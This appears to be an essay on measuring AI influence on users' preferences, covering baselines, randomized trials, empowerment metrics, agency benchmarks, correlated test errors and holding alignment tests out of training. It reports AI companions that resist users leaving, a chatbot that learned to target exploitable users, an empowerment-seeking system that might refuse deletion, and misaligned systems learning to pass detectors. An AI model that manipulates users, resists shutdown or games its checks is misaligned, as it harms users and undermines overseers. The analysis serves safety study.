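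An alternative is to find out how people want to be changed. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish meta-preferences, about what one's preferences should be, from preference-change preferences, about how one comes to have them. Meta-preferences are close to Frankfurt's higher-order desires, but preference-change preferences are more useful here. Before her first conversation, the accountant might say that an adviser may change her mind with facts, arguments and introductions to teachers, but not with praise or by keeping quiet about the drawbacks. At the end of the year, her friends could check the transcripts against that list without deciding whether teaching is right for her.

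This would supply some of the information missing from the Bob and Diana cases. Diana may have asked for a trainer who nags, but Bob certainly didn't ask anyone to convert him. Carroll and colleagues say their model can't represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions score what happens in the world and not changes in a person's cognitive state.

This may work less well when nobody can foresee the change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform a person in ways she can't grasp in advance. Someone who has never taught, for example, may be unable to say whether she would accept becoming a person who lives for teaching. A preference about methods has an advantage here over one about results, because she can agree to be persuaded by honest argument without knowing where it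 will lead.

But she can't foresee every method. In January she would hardly have thought to object to a company choosing among twenty versions of her adviser by how glad their users were. A broad clause such as "don't manipulate me" would cover that, but somebody else would have to decide what counts as manipulation. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people before each item that might change them, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It is easier to warn about a violent scene than about an adviser's habit of mentioning seven points in favour of teaching and one against, because no single message would need a warning.

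The earlier answer is also open to influence, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge. If an adviser needs permission to change people, developers will sooner or later compare ways of requesting it and settle on one that leaves people little chance to refuse. Someone else could ask before the adviser's first conversation, but the answer would become outdated. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the first instruction binds her, her past preference overrides her present one. If the second cancels it, the assistant could have brought about that change itself by soothing her worries about her health in the months in between.

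A partial compromise would let the accountant tighten her conditions at any time but loosen them only after talking to someone other than the adviser. This might irritate her, and it would protect her only from influence that such a conversation can undo.

### Where the baseline comes from

We can't observe the accountant who never met the adviser, so we have to estimate what she would have wanted. Asking the real accountant doesn't help much, because people can be wrong about how a system affected them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) also warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that the question itself may incline people to say the system affected them. They reject the simplest estimate, that she would have stayed as she was, because people change without being manipulated, often for the better.

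It isn't clear what "without the adviser" means, since she might otherwise have used a rival chatbot, seen a human careers counsellor or talked to nobody. Ashton and Franklin criticize an earlier proposal that defined natural changes in a recommender's users as the changes that random recommendations would produce. Random recommendations are easy to simulate, but people don't read at random when nobody recommends anything.

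The company has the best data for estimating what its users would have wanted without the system, but it also has a strong interest in the result. If 30% of its users end up wanting to change career and it predicts that 25% would have wanted to anyway, it appears responsible for 5 percentage points. If an honest estimate would be 18%, it is responsible for 12. Nobody can check the forecast, and the company could hide more than half of its influence by adjusting it slightly.

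Even a correct estimate of what someone would have wanted without the system would not show what they ought to want. A girl whose family has taught her that university is for her brothers may never want to go without outside influence. A tutor who changes her mind moves her far from that baseline, while one who respects her supposed lack of interest doesn't move her at all. Teaching and therapy are meant to change people, and good teaching changes them more than bad teaching does.

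Changes that happen without a system can be ambiguous too. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), some participants considered fewer factors when judging moral cases in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them or stopped paying attention, and a system that learned from their judgments would need to distinguish the two.

It seems better, then, to use distance from the baseline to measure how much an influencer changed a person's preferences, and to argue separately about whether the influence was acceptable. Frankfurt's supporters could agree, though they would add that the distance doesn't show whether a preference is the person's own. They might still want to know how many people's preferences a single company has changed.

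### Randomized comparison groups

Random assignment lets us measure the baseline instead of forecasting it. Suppose 2,000 people apply for the adviser and a lottery gives it to half of them. A year later, 300 of the 1,000 users want to change career, compared with 180 of the 1,000 who didn't get it. The lottery makes the two groups alike on average, so the adviser raised the share of people who want to change career by about 12 percentage points, give or take 4.

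We learn less from this about any one user. If the adviser never put anybody off changing career, 180 of the 300 would have wanted to change anyway, and the other 120, or 40%, want to because of the adviser. But it may have talked some people into a change and others out of one. At the extreme, all 180 who would otherwise have wanted a change lost interest, and all 300 who now want one do so because of the adviser. The accountant's friends would learn only that the adviser caused the wish in somewhere between 40% and 100% of people like her.

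The choice of comparison group also determines what the experiment measures. If the comparison group has no adviser, the 12-point difference includes the effect of any honest information people received. Her friends don't object to that effect, so they would learn more from adding a third group, whose adviser the company hadn't tuned for gladness. If 27% of that group wanted to change career, 9 of the 12 points would come from having an adviser at all and 3 from the tuning. Groups of 1,000 are too small to establish a 3-point difference, since the margin of error is about 4 points. A company with millions of users could put 10,000 people in each group, which would reduce the margin to about 1.3 points.

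Even in large groups, averages can hide targeting like that of Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot. An adviser that pushed equal numbers of people in opposite directions would show no average effect. A regulator could still use the average to limit a company's total influence. Such a limit is sometimes called an influence budget.

A harder problem is that the comparison group lives among the users. Tomašev and colleagues model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant, and each person's values respond to her circumstances, her friends and her assistant. The assistant's picture of her is always slightly out of date, so it pulls her back towards the person she was. In the model, people rely on an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if both have lost touch with the world around them.

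Their equations can also show what happens to a comparison group, using some invented rates. Suppose circumstances shift by one unit a month, and each person closes a tenth of the gap between her values and her circumstances every month. Without assistants, everyone settles 10 units behind, where a tenth of the gap equals the monthly shift. Now suppose everyone has an assistant whose picture of her closes a tenth of the gap between it and her each month, and the assistant pulls her 30% of the way towards that picture each month. The picture settles 10 units behind her, so the assistant pulls her back 3 units a month, and she settles 40 units behind her circumstances.

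Finally, if one person loses her assistant but her friends keep theirs and pull her a tenth of the way towards them each month, she settles 25 units behind. A researcher who compared her with her friends would find a gap of 15 units and attribute it to the assistants, but the assistants had set her friends back by 30. The comparison misses half the effect because the assistants also set her back, through her friends.

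Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning each town or workplace to a single group, so that most of a person's friends are in her group. They would have to do so before the adviser became common. The accountant's company could start with its next version, since it already tests versions against one another. It would need to keep some towns or workplaces on the old version for at least a year and ask people in both groups what they want as well as how glad they are.

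## Is the ability to change one's mind a safer test?

Randomized comparisons take at least a year and thousands of people. In the meantime, the accountant's friends could look at what she can still do, rather than what she wants. Could she stop using the adviser tomorrow? Does she hear from anyone who thinks teaching is a mistake? Would her old firm take her back? If teaching went badly, could she stop wanting to do it?

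An adviser can change what the accountant says by changing her, but some of these facts don't depend on what she thinks or feels. Growing fond of the adviser won't make her old firm any more likely to keep a job open for her. An inspector could sign up as a customer, ask the adviser for the best case against teaching, and then try to cancel, without asking the accountant anything.

Faking an ability can also cost more than providing it. To pass inspection with an exit that doesn't work, a company would need a working exit for inspectors, a broken one for customers and a way to tell the two groups apart, so it is usually cheaper to give everyone the working exit. But this is only a presumption. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to pick out exploitable users without being told to, and a company that loses a lot of money when people leave may decide that a fake exit is worth the expense.

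### Trying the doors

| Ability | What an inspector could check | What an influencer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system | Cancel an account and see whether contact stops | Make leaving feel like a betrayal |
| Meet opposing views | Ask for the case against, and see who else she talks to | Teach her to discount it |
| Reverse the decision | Job offers, deadlines, refunds, the cost of going back | Make going back look like failure |
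| Give up the preference | Very little without examining her | Strengthen the preference itself |

The last ability is close to the one in Mele's condition on unsheddable attitudes, and it is the hardest to check from outside. The ability to leave is the easiest to check, and some products fail even that test. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) quotes a user who had deleted a chat's history, turned off its messages and archived it, but still got notifications from it most days. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes AI companions that resist when users try to end the relationship, and warns about companions that threaten suicide. An inspector could discover these defects by trying to leave.

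A working exit may still be hard to use. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied people who protested when OpenAI decided to retire its model GPT-4o. ChatGPT was central to their work and studies, which made it hard to leave. Some also thought of their companion as inseparable from that model, so recreating it with another provider made no sense to them. Checking that the cancel button worked would not have revealed these difficulties.

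Forcing people to stop using a companion chatbot is not enough either. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) recommends helping teenagers leave on their own terms, because sudden restrictions can make them feel that a companion has died.

Opposing views can help a lot when they arrive at the right moment. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), 488 people took advice from a chatbot with a hidden objective. Those who saw disclosures of its incentives and tactics during the conversation shifted 78% less towards that objective than those who didn't. This is more encouraging than Velez and colleagues' result, in which people recognised that a chatbot was openly trying to persuade them and still changed their minds. But some people who knew about the manipulation neither resisted nor left, so staying doesn't show that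 a person is content or unaware.

Who controls the exit also matters. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that an open door doesn't make someone free if a doorkeeper could shut it whenever he liked. Otherwise, people could make themselves free by flattering the doorkeeper into leaving it open, which seems absurd. The accountant can cancel today, but if the company could remove the cancel button in its next update, she depends on its goodwill. An inspector should therefore read the contract as well as test the button.

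### Measuring options in bits

Researchers have a formal measure of what someone can still bring about. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 and called it empowerment. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and later states of the world, or roughly how much her choice of action could determine what happens:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

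Here A is her action, S′ is the later state, and p(a) is the probability of each action. H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits, and I is mutual information, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The formula uses the action probabilities that make I largest.

Suppose she has four actions and each reliably leads to a different career. If she picks each with probability ¼, an observer starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about her career. Learning her action removes all of it, so her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If all four actions lead to teaching, there is no uncertainty to remove, so her empowerment is 0. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) sets out the general rule that empowerment in a world without chance is the logarithm of the number of states a person can reach.

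Empowerment is lower when the outcomes of actions are partly due to chance. If each of her two actions leads to the intended career 90% of the time and to the other career 10% of the time, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if both outcomes were certain.

An extra action doesn't raise empowerment if it has the same effect as an existing one. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives an example with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. Empowerment there is exactly 1 bit, because there are only two distinct outcomes. An adviser therefore can't raise the score by listing 99 routes into the same teaching job.

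The measure also doesn't account for what she is likely to do. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that the measure concerns only how an agent could affect the world. Although an adviser can't raise the score by making her glad, it can make three of the four careers repugnant to her without lowering the score.

### Assistants trained to empower people

Developers can also train a system to raise this kind of measure. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) did so with a programming assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They cut each human-written program off at a random point and had a language model estimate how predictable the next stretch of text was. They then trained the assistant to write only the longest stretch that stayed above a chosen level of probability. The assistant fills in the routine code and hands control back where the programmer has a real decision to make.

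In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The study was small, but stopping when the user has a decision to make seems a good habit for an adviser too.

The rule would be harder to apply to the accountant, because influence can make a choice predictable. By December, anyone could predict that she will apply to teacher-training courses. An assistant that followed the rule might treat the application as routine and fill it in, even though the assistant should leave the choice of career to her.

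Helping one person can also reduce what another can do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a small grid to help a user while a bystander pursued her own goals. They measured *effective* empowerment, which is the mutual information under the actions people actually take rather than the maximum over possible ones. An assistant trained to raise the user's empowerment lowered the bystander's in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Sometimes it stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach.

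Assistants that inferred the user's goal and pursued it did worse, harming the bystander in 49% to 96% of layouts, with the highest rate when the assistant could freeze her in place. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective helped her in about half of the layouts where she had lost out, but it significantly reduced the user's success. These experiments used grid worlds with very simple simulated people, but a career adviser that reserved course places for all its undecided users would similarly keep their options open by taking places from everyone else.

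Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different measure, based on whether people can attain goals. For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the chance that she would attain it if she pursued it, discounted for delay. Her power is

log₂ Σ over g of C(g)^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2. Four certain careers again give 2 bits. Four careers with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, the same as one certain career, because the measure strongly favours reliable options.

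It also allows for human error. In one of their models, people make more mistakes as the menu grows. With ζ = 2 and a fairly error-prone person, the best menu has about six options, from which she gets the one she wants 60% of the time. With 50 options she gets it only 13% of the time, and her power falls from about 1.1 bits to slightly below zero. Giving the accountant too many brochures would therefore count against the adviser.

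A system that pursued this objective would tend to ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. Heitzig and Potham also expect that it would usually let people pause it, but that in most cases it would prevent them from destroying it, because that would permanently end the help it gives them. To preserve the accountant's power, an adviser built this way might refuse to let her delete it, and so fail the simplest test of exit while doing well on their measure.

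### Scoring the assistant's manners

Benchmarks of agency support measure how an assistant behaves, which is much easier than measuring what its users can do. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. For each behaviour, one language model wrote the users' messages and another marked the replies, deducting points for listed faults.

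In the tests of important decisions, a simulated user asked the assistant to make a major life choice for her, such as whether to quit a job, and promised to act on the answer. The average score was 39%. The assistant typically hesitated and then recommended something anyway. Anthropic's models scored highest overall across the six behaviours, but lowest at avoiding value manipulation. The value manipulation tests gave the user an eccentric value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and checked whether the assistant respected it or steered her towards money and other conventional benefits.

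More recent models still have trouble with this. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in six-turn conversations with simulated users. On criteria adapted from HumanAgencyBench, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 72.7% of conversations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 45.8%. One assistant began with a recommendation when a user was choosing between two jobs.

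These scores are useful for finding bad habits, but an adviser could easily improve them. It could present seven points in favour of teaching and one against, ask whether the accountant had any questions, and tell her the decision was hers alone. That would look like deferring an important decision. Human judges don't offer a firm standard either. The 468 people who marked replies for Sturgeon and colleagues agreed with one another only weakly (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement).

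*ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes tracking the user instead, to see whether months of help make her more or less able to act without it. Warning signs would include fewer attempts to do things alone and distress when the assistant is unavailable. This test is closer to what matters, and an assistant can't pass it just by using polite phrases.

### Many trivial options

A company could also supply plenty of options that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two assistants over three steps. The first blocks all four of the person's possible goals but gives her seven switches. At each step she can flip one switch or none, which makes eight choices, so her empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The second freezes the switches and lets her attain any of the four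 goals. She can reach one goal at one of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 possible histories, so her empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits, lower than with the assistant that blocks all her goals.

In the accountant's case, the switches might control the adviser's voice, name and window colour. A settings page full of such switches could score higher than a frank conversation about four careers.

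Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that measuring information can't distinguish a working control from a miswired one. In their example, a person has two possible goals and attains whichever she pursues 90% of the time. If someone swaps the connections, pursuing either goal leads to the other's outcome, and she never gets what she wants. In both cases the outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about her goal, because it identifies the goal 90% of the time and reveals nothing otherwise. Similarly, a "leave" button that renewed her subscription and a "renew" button that cancelled it would pass an audit that checked only whether the buttons did different things.

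Counting attainable goals solves both problems, as long as someone decides what counts as a goal. If the list of goals includes "the third switch is up", trivial options count again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that different lists give different numbers, and that a system maximizing attainable goals can game the choice of list.

### Every door open

An influencer might leave every option open. For example, one of the accountant's colleagues is equally able to stay in his job, teach, train as a nurse or open a café, and is equally likely to do each. His adviser keeps all four careers within reach, makes cancelling easy and never lies. Over a year of conversation, it makes teaching so attractive that his chance of choosing it rises to 97% and his chance of choosing each of the others falls to 1%.

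| Measure | Before | After the adviser shaped his wish | If he had become as certain on his own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Heitzig and Potham's power (ζ = 2) | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 2 bits | 0.24 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Working exit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of these measures don't detect the change. Effective empowerment does, but it falls just as far for a man who made up his own mind. The most committed people, including Luther, would score lowest on it.

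The measures leave out the colleague's desires for a good reason. IEET's *Freedom* describes a prisoner who adapts his preferences to those of the warden. If freedom meant only not having one's desires frustrated, the prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell. The measures avoid that conclusion by also counting options a person doesn't want. But the colleague's case is the reverse, because he has the options and someone has influenced his desires.

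The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes freedom, which generally concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentic. Tests of what people can do mostly measure freedom, and a person can be free to act on a desire that isn't his own. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment covers distorted beliefs and inauthentic value judgments, which a person can have without losing any options.

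An obvious fix is to count the person's future beliefs and preferences among the states he can reach. *Constructive Alignment* argues that preserving someone's options requires modelling how a system affects their development, not only what happens in the outside world. This seems right as a description of what we care about, but as a test it loses the main advantage of looking at exits and job offers. To find out whether the colleague could come to want something else, an inspector would have to rely on his answers, his reasons or a forecast of his behaviour. An adviser can influence his answers and reasons, and its company may supply the forecast.

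An outside observer may still be able to detect part of the problem. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) uses the term "preference inversion" for cases where a person prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it adequately alone, and discounts or denies the loss. All three conditions must hold, so a person who delegates to save time and knows what she has given up doesn't qualify. An observer could check her ability by asking her to do the task unaided. If the accountant couldn't decide where to live without consulting the adviser, her friends would have learned something they couldn't tell from her gladness. If she could, they would know that her judgment still works, but not whether the adviser had shaped the values she judges by.

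### Which options are worth having?

Substantive accounts of autonomy specify more of what a person needs, which, depending on the account, may be self-respect, real options, adequate information or independence from other people's control when she forms her plans. These conditions catch much of what counting options misses. Seven switches aren't real options, and the accountant lacked adequate information because she never learned how many new teachers leave the job, even though she was free to look it up.

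They are also harder to satisfy by changing how the person feels. An adviser can make her feel well informed in an afternoon, but it can only inform her by telling her things, and an inspector can compare what it told her with what experienced teachers think she should know.

The difficulty is that somebody has to decide what belongs on the list. Suppose a woman thinks carefully for years and then enters a convent, where a superior will decide where she lives and what work she does. If autonomy requires continued independence, she isn't autonomous, however freely she chose. To protect her autonomy, an adviser trained to meet that standard might try to talk her out of going.

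The Stanford Encyclopedia reports one defence, that a purely procedural account can't explain why people value autonomy so much. Another is to keep the list of required values short. A "weakly substantive" account can fit a liberal society if reasonable people with different ways of life could all accept the values it relies on. A nun and a trade unionist could probably agree that nobody should hide important facts from someone who is choosing a career. They are less likely to agree on how much self-respect is enough, or on whether a life with few options is worse.

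So there is a trade-off between neutrality and resistance to gaming. Treating every option alike takes no side about how to live, but it lets a company raise the count by adding trivial switches. Excluding the switches requires a judgment about what matters, and the more empty choices an assessor wants to rule out, the more such judgments she has to make. These judgments seem to me to compromise neutrality least when they are about information, though someone must still decide which facts are important.

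### Why resistance to gaming isn't enough

The accountant's height is extremely hard for an adviser to change, but nobody would use her height as a test of her autonomy. A measure that resists gaming keeps measuring whatever it measured before, and a further argument is needed to connect that to autonomy.

The argument only partly succeeds for a working exit. A broken exit is a good reason to investigate, because someone who can't leave an adviser is more exposed to whatever it does next. But Frankfurt's willing addict can't escape his craving, and on Frankfurt's view the craving is still his own. A defender of that view could accept that exits are much harder to fake than gladness and still deny that they affect whose desire it is. For anyone who thinks an engineered desire isn't a person's own, the colleague with four open doors shows that a working exit doesn't prove a desire is the person's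 own either.

The case for measuring these abilities is stronger than the case for using them to decide whose preference is authentic. Sturgeon and colleagues say developers shouldn't treat their scores as targets. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a statistic that auditors could compute from usage logs as "a monitor rather than a training signal".

A regulator can also require working exits without settling what autonomy is. The company would have to let people leave, delete their data and hear the case against its advice. Neither the woman entering the convent nor the accountant would have to pass a test. Even someone who agrees with Frankfurt could support the rule, because people are entitled to leave.

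## Does it help to combine tests or keep them out of the system's objective?

An adviser may be able to make people glad without being able to provide a working exit, or may leave every exit open and still have changed what people want. Requiring both gladness and a working exit ought to be safer than requiring only one. It might also help if the company used its tests only to check the adviser and never to train it.

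### Five conditions on one adviser

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, combines five conditions that limit how a system may change a person. In their model, the system tries to improve her well-being, as the system estimates it, over the whole time they interact. Her preferences at time t, written θₜ, are layered from passing wants to practical goals, long-term commitments and finally values.

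Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers. D_coh measures how differently they would have her act in her situation at the time, sₜ, and the total has to stay within a tolerance, ε_coh:

Σ over t of γᵗ × D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

If γ is below 1, later conflicts count for less.

Reflective endorsement limits regret. The person looks back on the whole course of events, τ, with the preferences she has at the end, θ_T. D_refl is high if she would rather have had some readily available alternative:

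D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Bounded influence limits how far the system moves her from a baseline. If π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline policy and d measures distance, then

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

is the gap between her expected preferences under the two. The sum of these gaps may not exceed an influence budget, B, and no single gap may exceed δ_max.

Epistemic integrity means that the system may not, at any step, increase the expected error in any of the factual beliefs behind her preferences. Empowerment under uncertainty means that the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it must protect her ability to shape her own future.

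An adviser could meet any one of these conditions without supporting anybody's autonomy. Inner coherence has the same loophole as other consistency scores. Kanwal and Tran want conflicts resolved in favour of a person's deeper commitments, but one of the measures they suggest, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is symmetric, so it would reward giving up the commitment just as much. Postponing a conflict would also improve the score. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 a month, a crisis two years away counts for only 8% of what it would count today.

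Whether a person reflectively endorses a choice can depend on when they are asked. The accountant might regret nothing in August, before her first term as a teacher, and a great deal by November, so her adviser's company would prefer to ask in August. Kanwal and Tran mention that a test could require endorsement over a period of time, which would make it harder to benefit from choosing a favorable date.

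The formula for bounded influence compares averages. If the adviser tossed a coin and then pushed the accountant hard towards teaching or equally hard towards the partnership, her expected preference might not move, and Δₜ would be zero. Kanwal and Tran also describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps how far her preference can be from the baseline at each moment, so her preference could still move that whole distance in an afternoon.

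An adviser can satisfy epistemic integrity by keeping quiet. Suppose the accountant thinks one new teacher in ten quits within five years, when the true figure is three in ten. If the adviser never raises the subject, her error does not change. The empowerment condition becomes less strict as the system becomes more certain, so an adviser that makes her easy to predict has less reason to protect her options.

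Applying the conditions together closes several of these loopholes. Talking the accountant out of a value she has held for twenty years would improve her coherence but use up a lot of the influence budget. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would win his endorsement but exceed the budget, and it would probably give him false beliefs too. An adviser that kept the accountant out of classrooms so that her wants and values never clashed would narrow her options. If it stayed within its budget but moved her somewhere she hated, she would say so when she looked back.

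A small push on someone who is nearly undecided can pass all five tests. Suppose we score the accountant's interest in teaching from 0 to 100, and she will retrain if it goes above 50. She would be at 48 without the adviser, but it moves her to 52 and keeps her there for a year. If δ_max is 5 and the budget is 50, this is within the limits, because twelve monthly gaps of 4 add up to 48. Both careers fit her values reasonably well, she is glad at the end, the adviser has told her nothing false, and her other options are still open. If a million users were spread evenly along the scale, the same push would change the careers of 40,000 of them, and the company could choose the direction of the push based on which colleges were paying it.

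Whether this damages anyone's autonomy is debatable. A person two points from the line was almost ready to teach anyway, and a frank friend might have moved her just as far. The five conditions can't distinguish the friend from the company, because both have the same effect on everything the conditions measure. The conditions can also exclude good influences such as inspiring teaching, so Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline in education might be a human tutor. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction.

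Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open the choice of baseline, the measures of conflict and regret, the distance d, the tolerances and the method for estimating factual error. These choices can determine the verdict. For example, setting δ_max to 3 would forbid the four-point push. The system also can't observe θₜ and has to infer it from what the person says and does, so in practice the adviser's compliance would depend partly on its own estimate of θₜ. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point, and it is a useful one, but a company that made these choices itself could approve nearly anything.

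### When tests fail together

Suppose three tests each wrongly pass 20% of inauthentic preferences. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) will pass all three. But if all three tests make the same errors, 20% will still pass, and the three tests together catch no more than one would alone.

In the earlier group of 1,000 people, 700 have authentic preferences. Each test passes 90% of those 700, and a person has to pass all three.

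| How the tests behave | Authentic preferences that pass | Inauthentic preferences that pass | Authentic share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 510 of 700 | 2 of 300 | 99.5% |
| All three always agree | 630 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 91% |
| An influencer gets 90% of inauthentic preferences through all three | 630 of 700 | 270 of 300 | 70% |

Independent tests are very good at excluding inauthentic preferences, but they also reject 190 people whose preferences are their own. In the last row, the influencer has raised each test's error rate and made the tests err in the same cases, so passing three tests is no evidence that a preference is authentic.

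An influencer doesn't have to study each test to do this. The accountant's gladness, her fluent reasons and her steady answers all depend partly on how much she wants to teach. If the adviser strengthens that desire, all three tend to improve. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt would say the signs agree because she is wholehearted.

Tests often share errors even when nobody is trying to fool them. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) reports on two AI agents that assessed the same 82,332 cases. Each was wrong between 19% and 20% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. Looking for disagreements between the agents would miss more than half of the system's errors.

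Hiring more AI judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time.

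Using different kinds of judge doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Checking the judges against one another can't find all of these errors either, because an error that every model makes consistently leaves no contradiction to detect (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

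Adding tests can make up for correlated errors, but it has a downside. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how many tests an AI model should have to pass before a developer releases it. In the example, there are 100 bad models for every good one, and each test passes 30% of the bad models and fails 5% of the good ones. The developer wants a 99% chance that a model that passes every test is good.

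| Correlation between the scores behind the tests | Tests needed | Good models that pass them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | under 10% |

If we used such a battery on people, we would be telling most self-governing adults that their preferences weren't their own. Pollanen also shows that underestimating the correlation can lead a developer to expect far too few bad releases. In another example with twelve tests, a developer who assumes a correlation of 0.2 expects to release 0.4 bad models, but the expected number is 4.3 if the true correlation is 0.4.

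These calculations treat the correlation as fixed, but the adviser can raise it by changing the person. Combining tests that depend on different things therefore makes more sense than asking the accountant more questions. Strengthening her wish to teach may improve every answer she gives, but it won't change the company's cancellation terms or what happened to people who never got the adviser.

Correlation between tests can also be useful. In one of Pollanen's examples, two groups pass each of two tests equally often, but members of one group always get the same result on both tests, while members of the other always pass one and fail the other. Neither test alone can tell the groups apart, but together they separate them perfectly. A perfect set of results across several tests might also be a warning, as a perfect stability score can be.

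### Keeping a test for the end

The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses invented numbers to show why it matters when a developer applies a test. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned AI, roughly one that pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned system needs only a small adjustment to pass. If the developer includes the test in training, the misaligned systems will probably learn to pass it, and a passing system will still have about a 10% chance of being aligned.

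If the developer instead saves the test for the end, discards any system that fails and starts again with another idea, the chance that a system that passes is aligned is 50%, because 9 aligned and 9 misaligned systems pass out of every 100. The post compares this with looking for someone who speaks French. You can stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, or put up a poster offering a fortune to anyone who translates it, but the poster will attract people with translation software.

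The same reasoning favours keeping a survey of whether users are glad out of the adviser's training. When Williams and colleagues filtered their booking chatbot's training data, it turned to a subtler tactic, which illustrates the risk of letting a check shape the system.

Another forum post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, replies that training on a test is sometimes better because it may improve the systems even if it ruins the test. For example, if training raised the aligned share from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than the 50% it would get by holding the test back, even if passing no longer showed that a system was aligned. Similarly, training an adviser to raise honest objections might help its users even if counting objections stopped being a useful test.

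The reply also points out that a test can deteriorate when developers train on something similar. For example, a company that trains on thumbs-up ratings gains little by holding back a question about gladness. The attempts also aren't really independent, because the same people usually come up with all the ideas. Each failure is therefore some evidence that the remaining ideas are worse than the developer hoped.

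Discarding the versions that fail a test is a weaker form of optimization than training on the results. When the accountant's company picks one of its twenty versions, the choice can use at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information from the test results. Training on millions of ratings can use far more, but the effects of repeated choices add up. Suppose half the versions that pass a first round of testing respect people's autonomy. A new test with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise that share to 90%. If the company instead makes slight variations on the survivors and repeats the old test, the manipulative versions may inherit the traits that let their predecessors pass, so the share that respects autonomy could stay at about half, however many rounds they pass.

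Market competition can have the same effect even if no one trains on the test. If customers buy only certified advisers, the companies whose products happen to pass will survive, and others will copy them. Pollanen's calculations don't cover this kind of selection either. They give the probability that a model chosen before testing is good, given that it passes. A winner picked afterwards from the models that passed may be less reliable.

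Monitoring can also gradually turn into training. If managers see a weekly autonomy score and keep adjusting the adviser until the score rises, they are optimizing for it, even if the process isn't automated. Some optimization pressure is unavoidable, because a test is useless if its results never change anything. But an occasional pass-or-fail test that can stop a release creates much less pressure than a score that everyone tries to improve.

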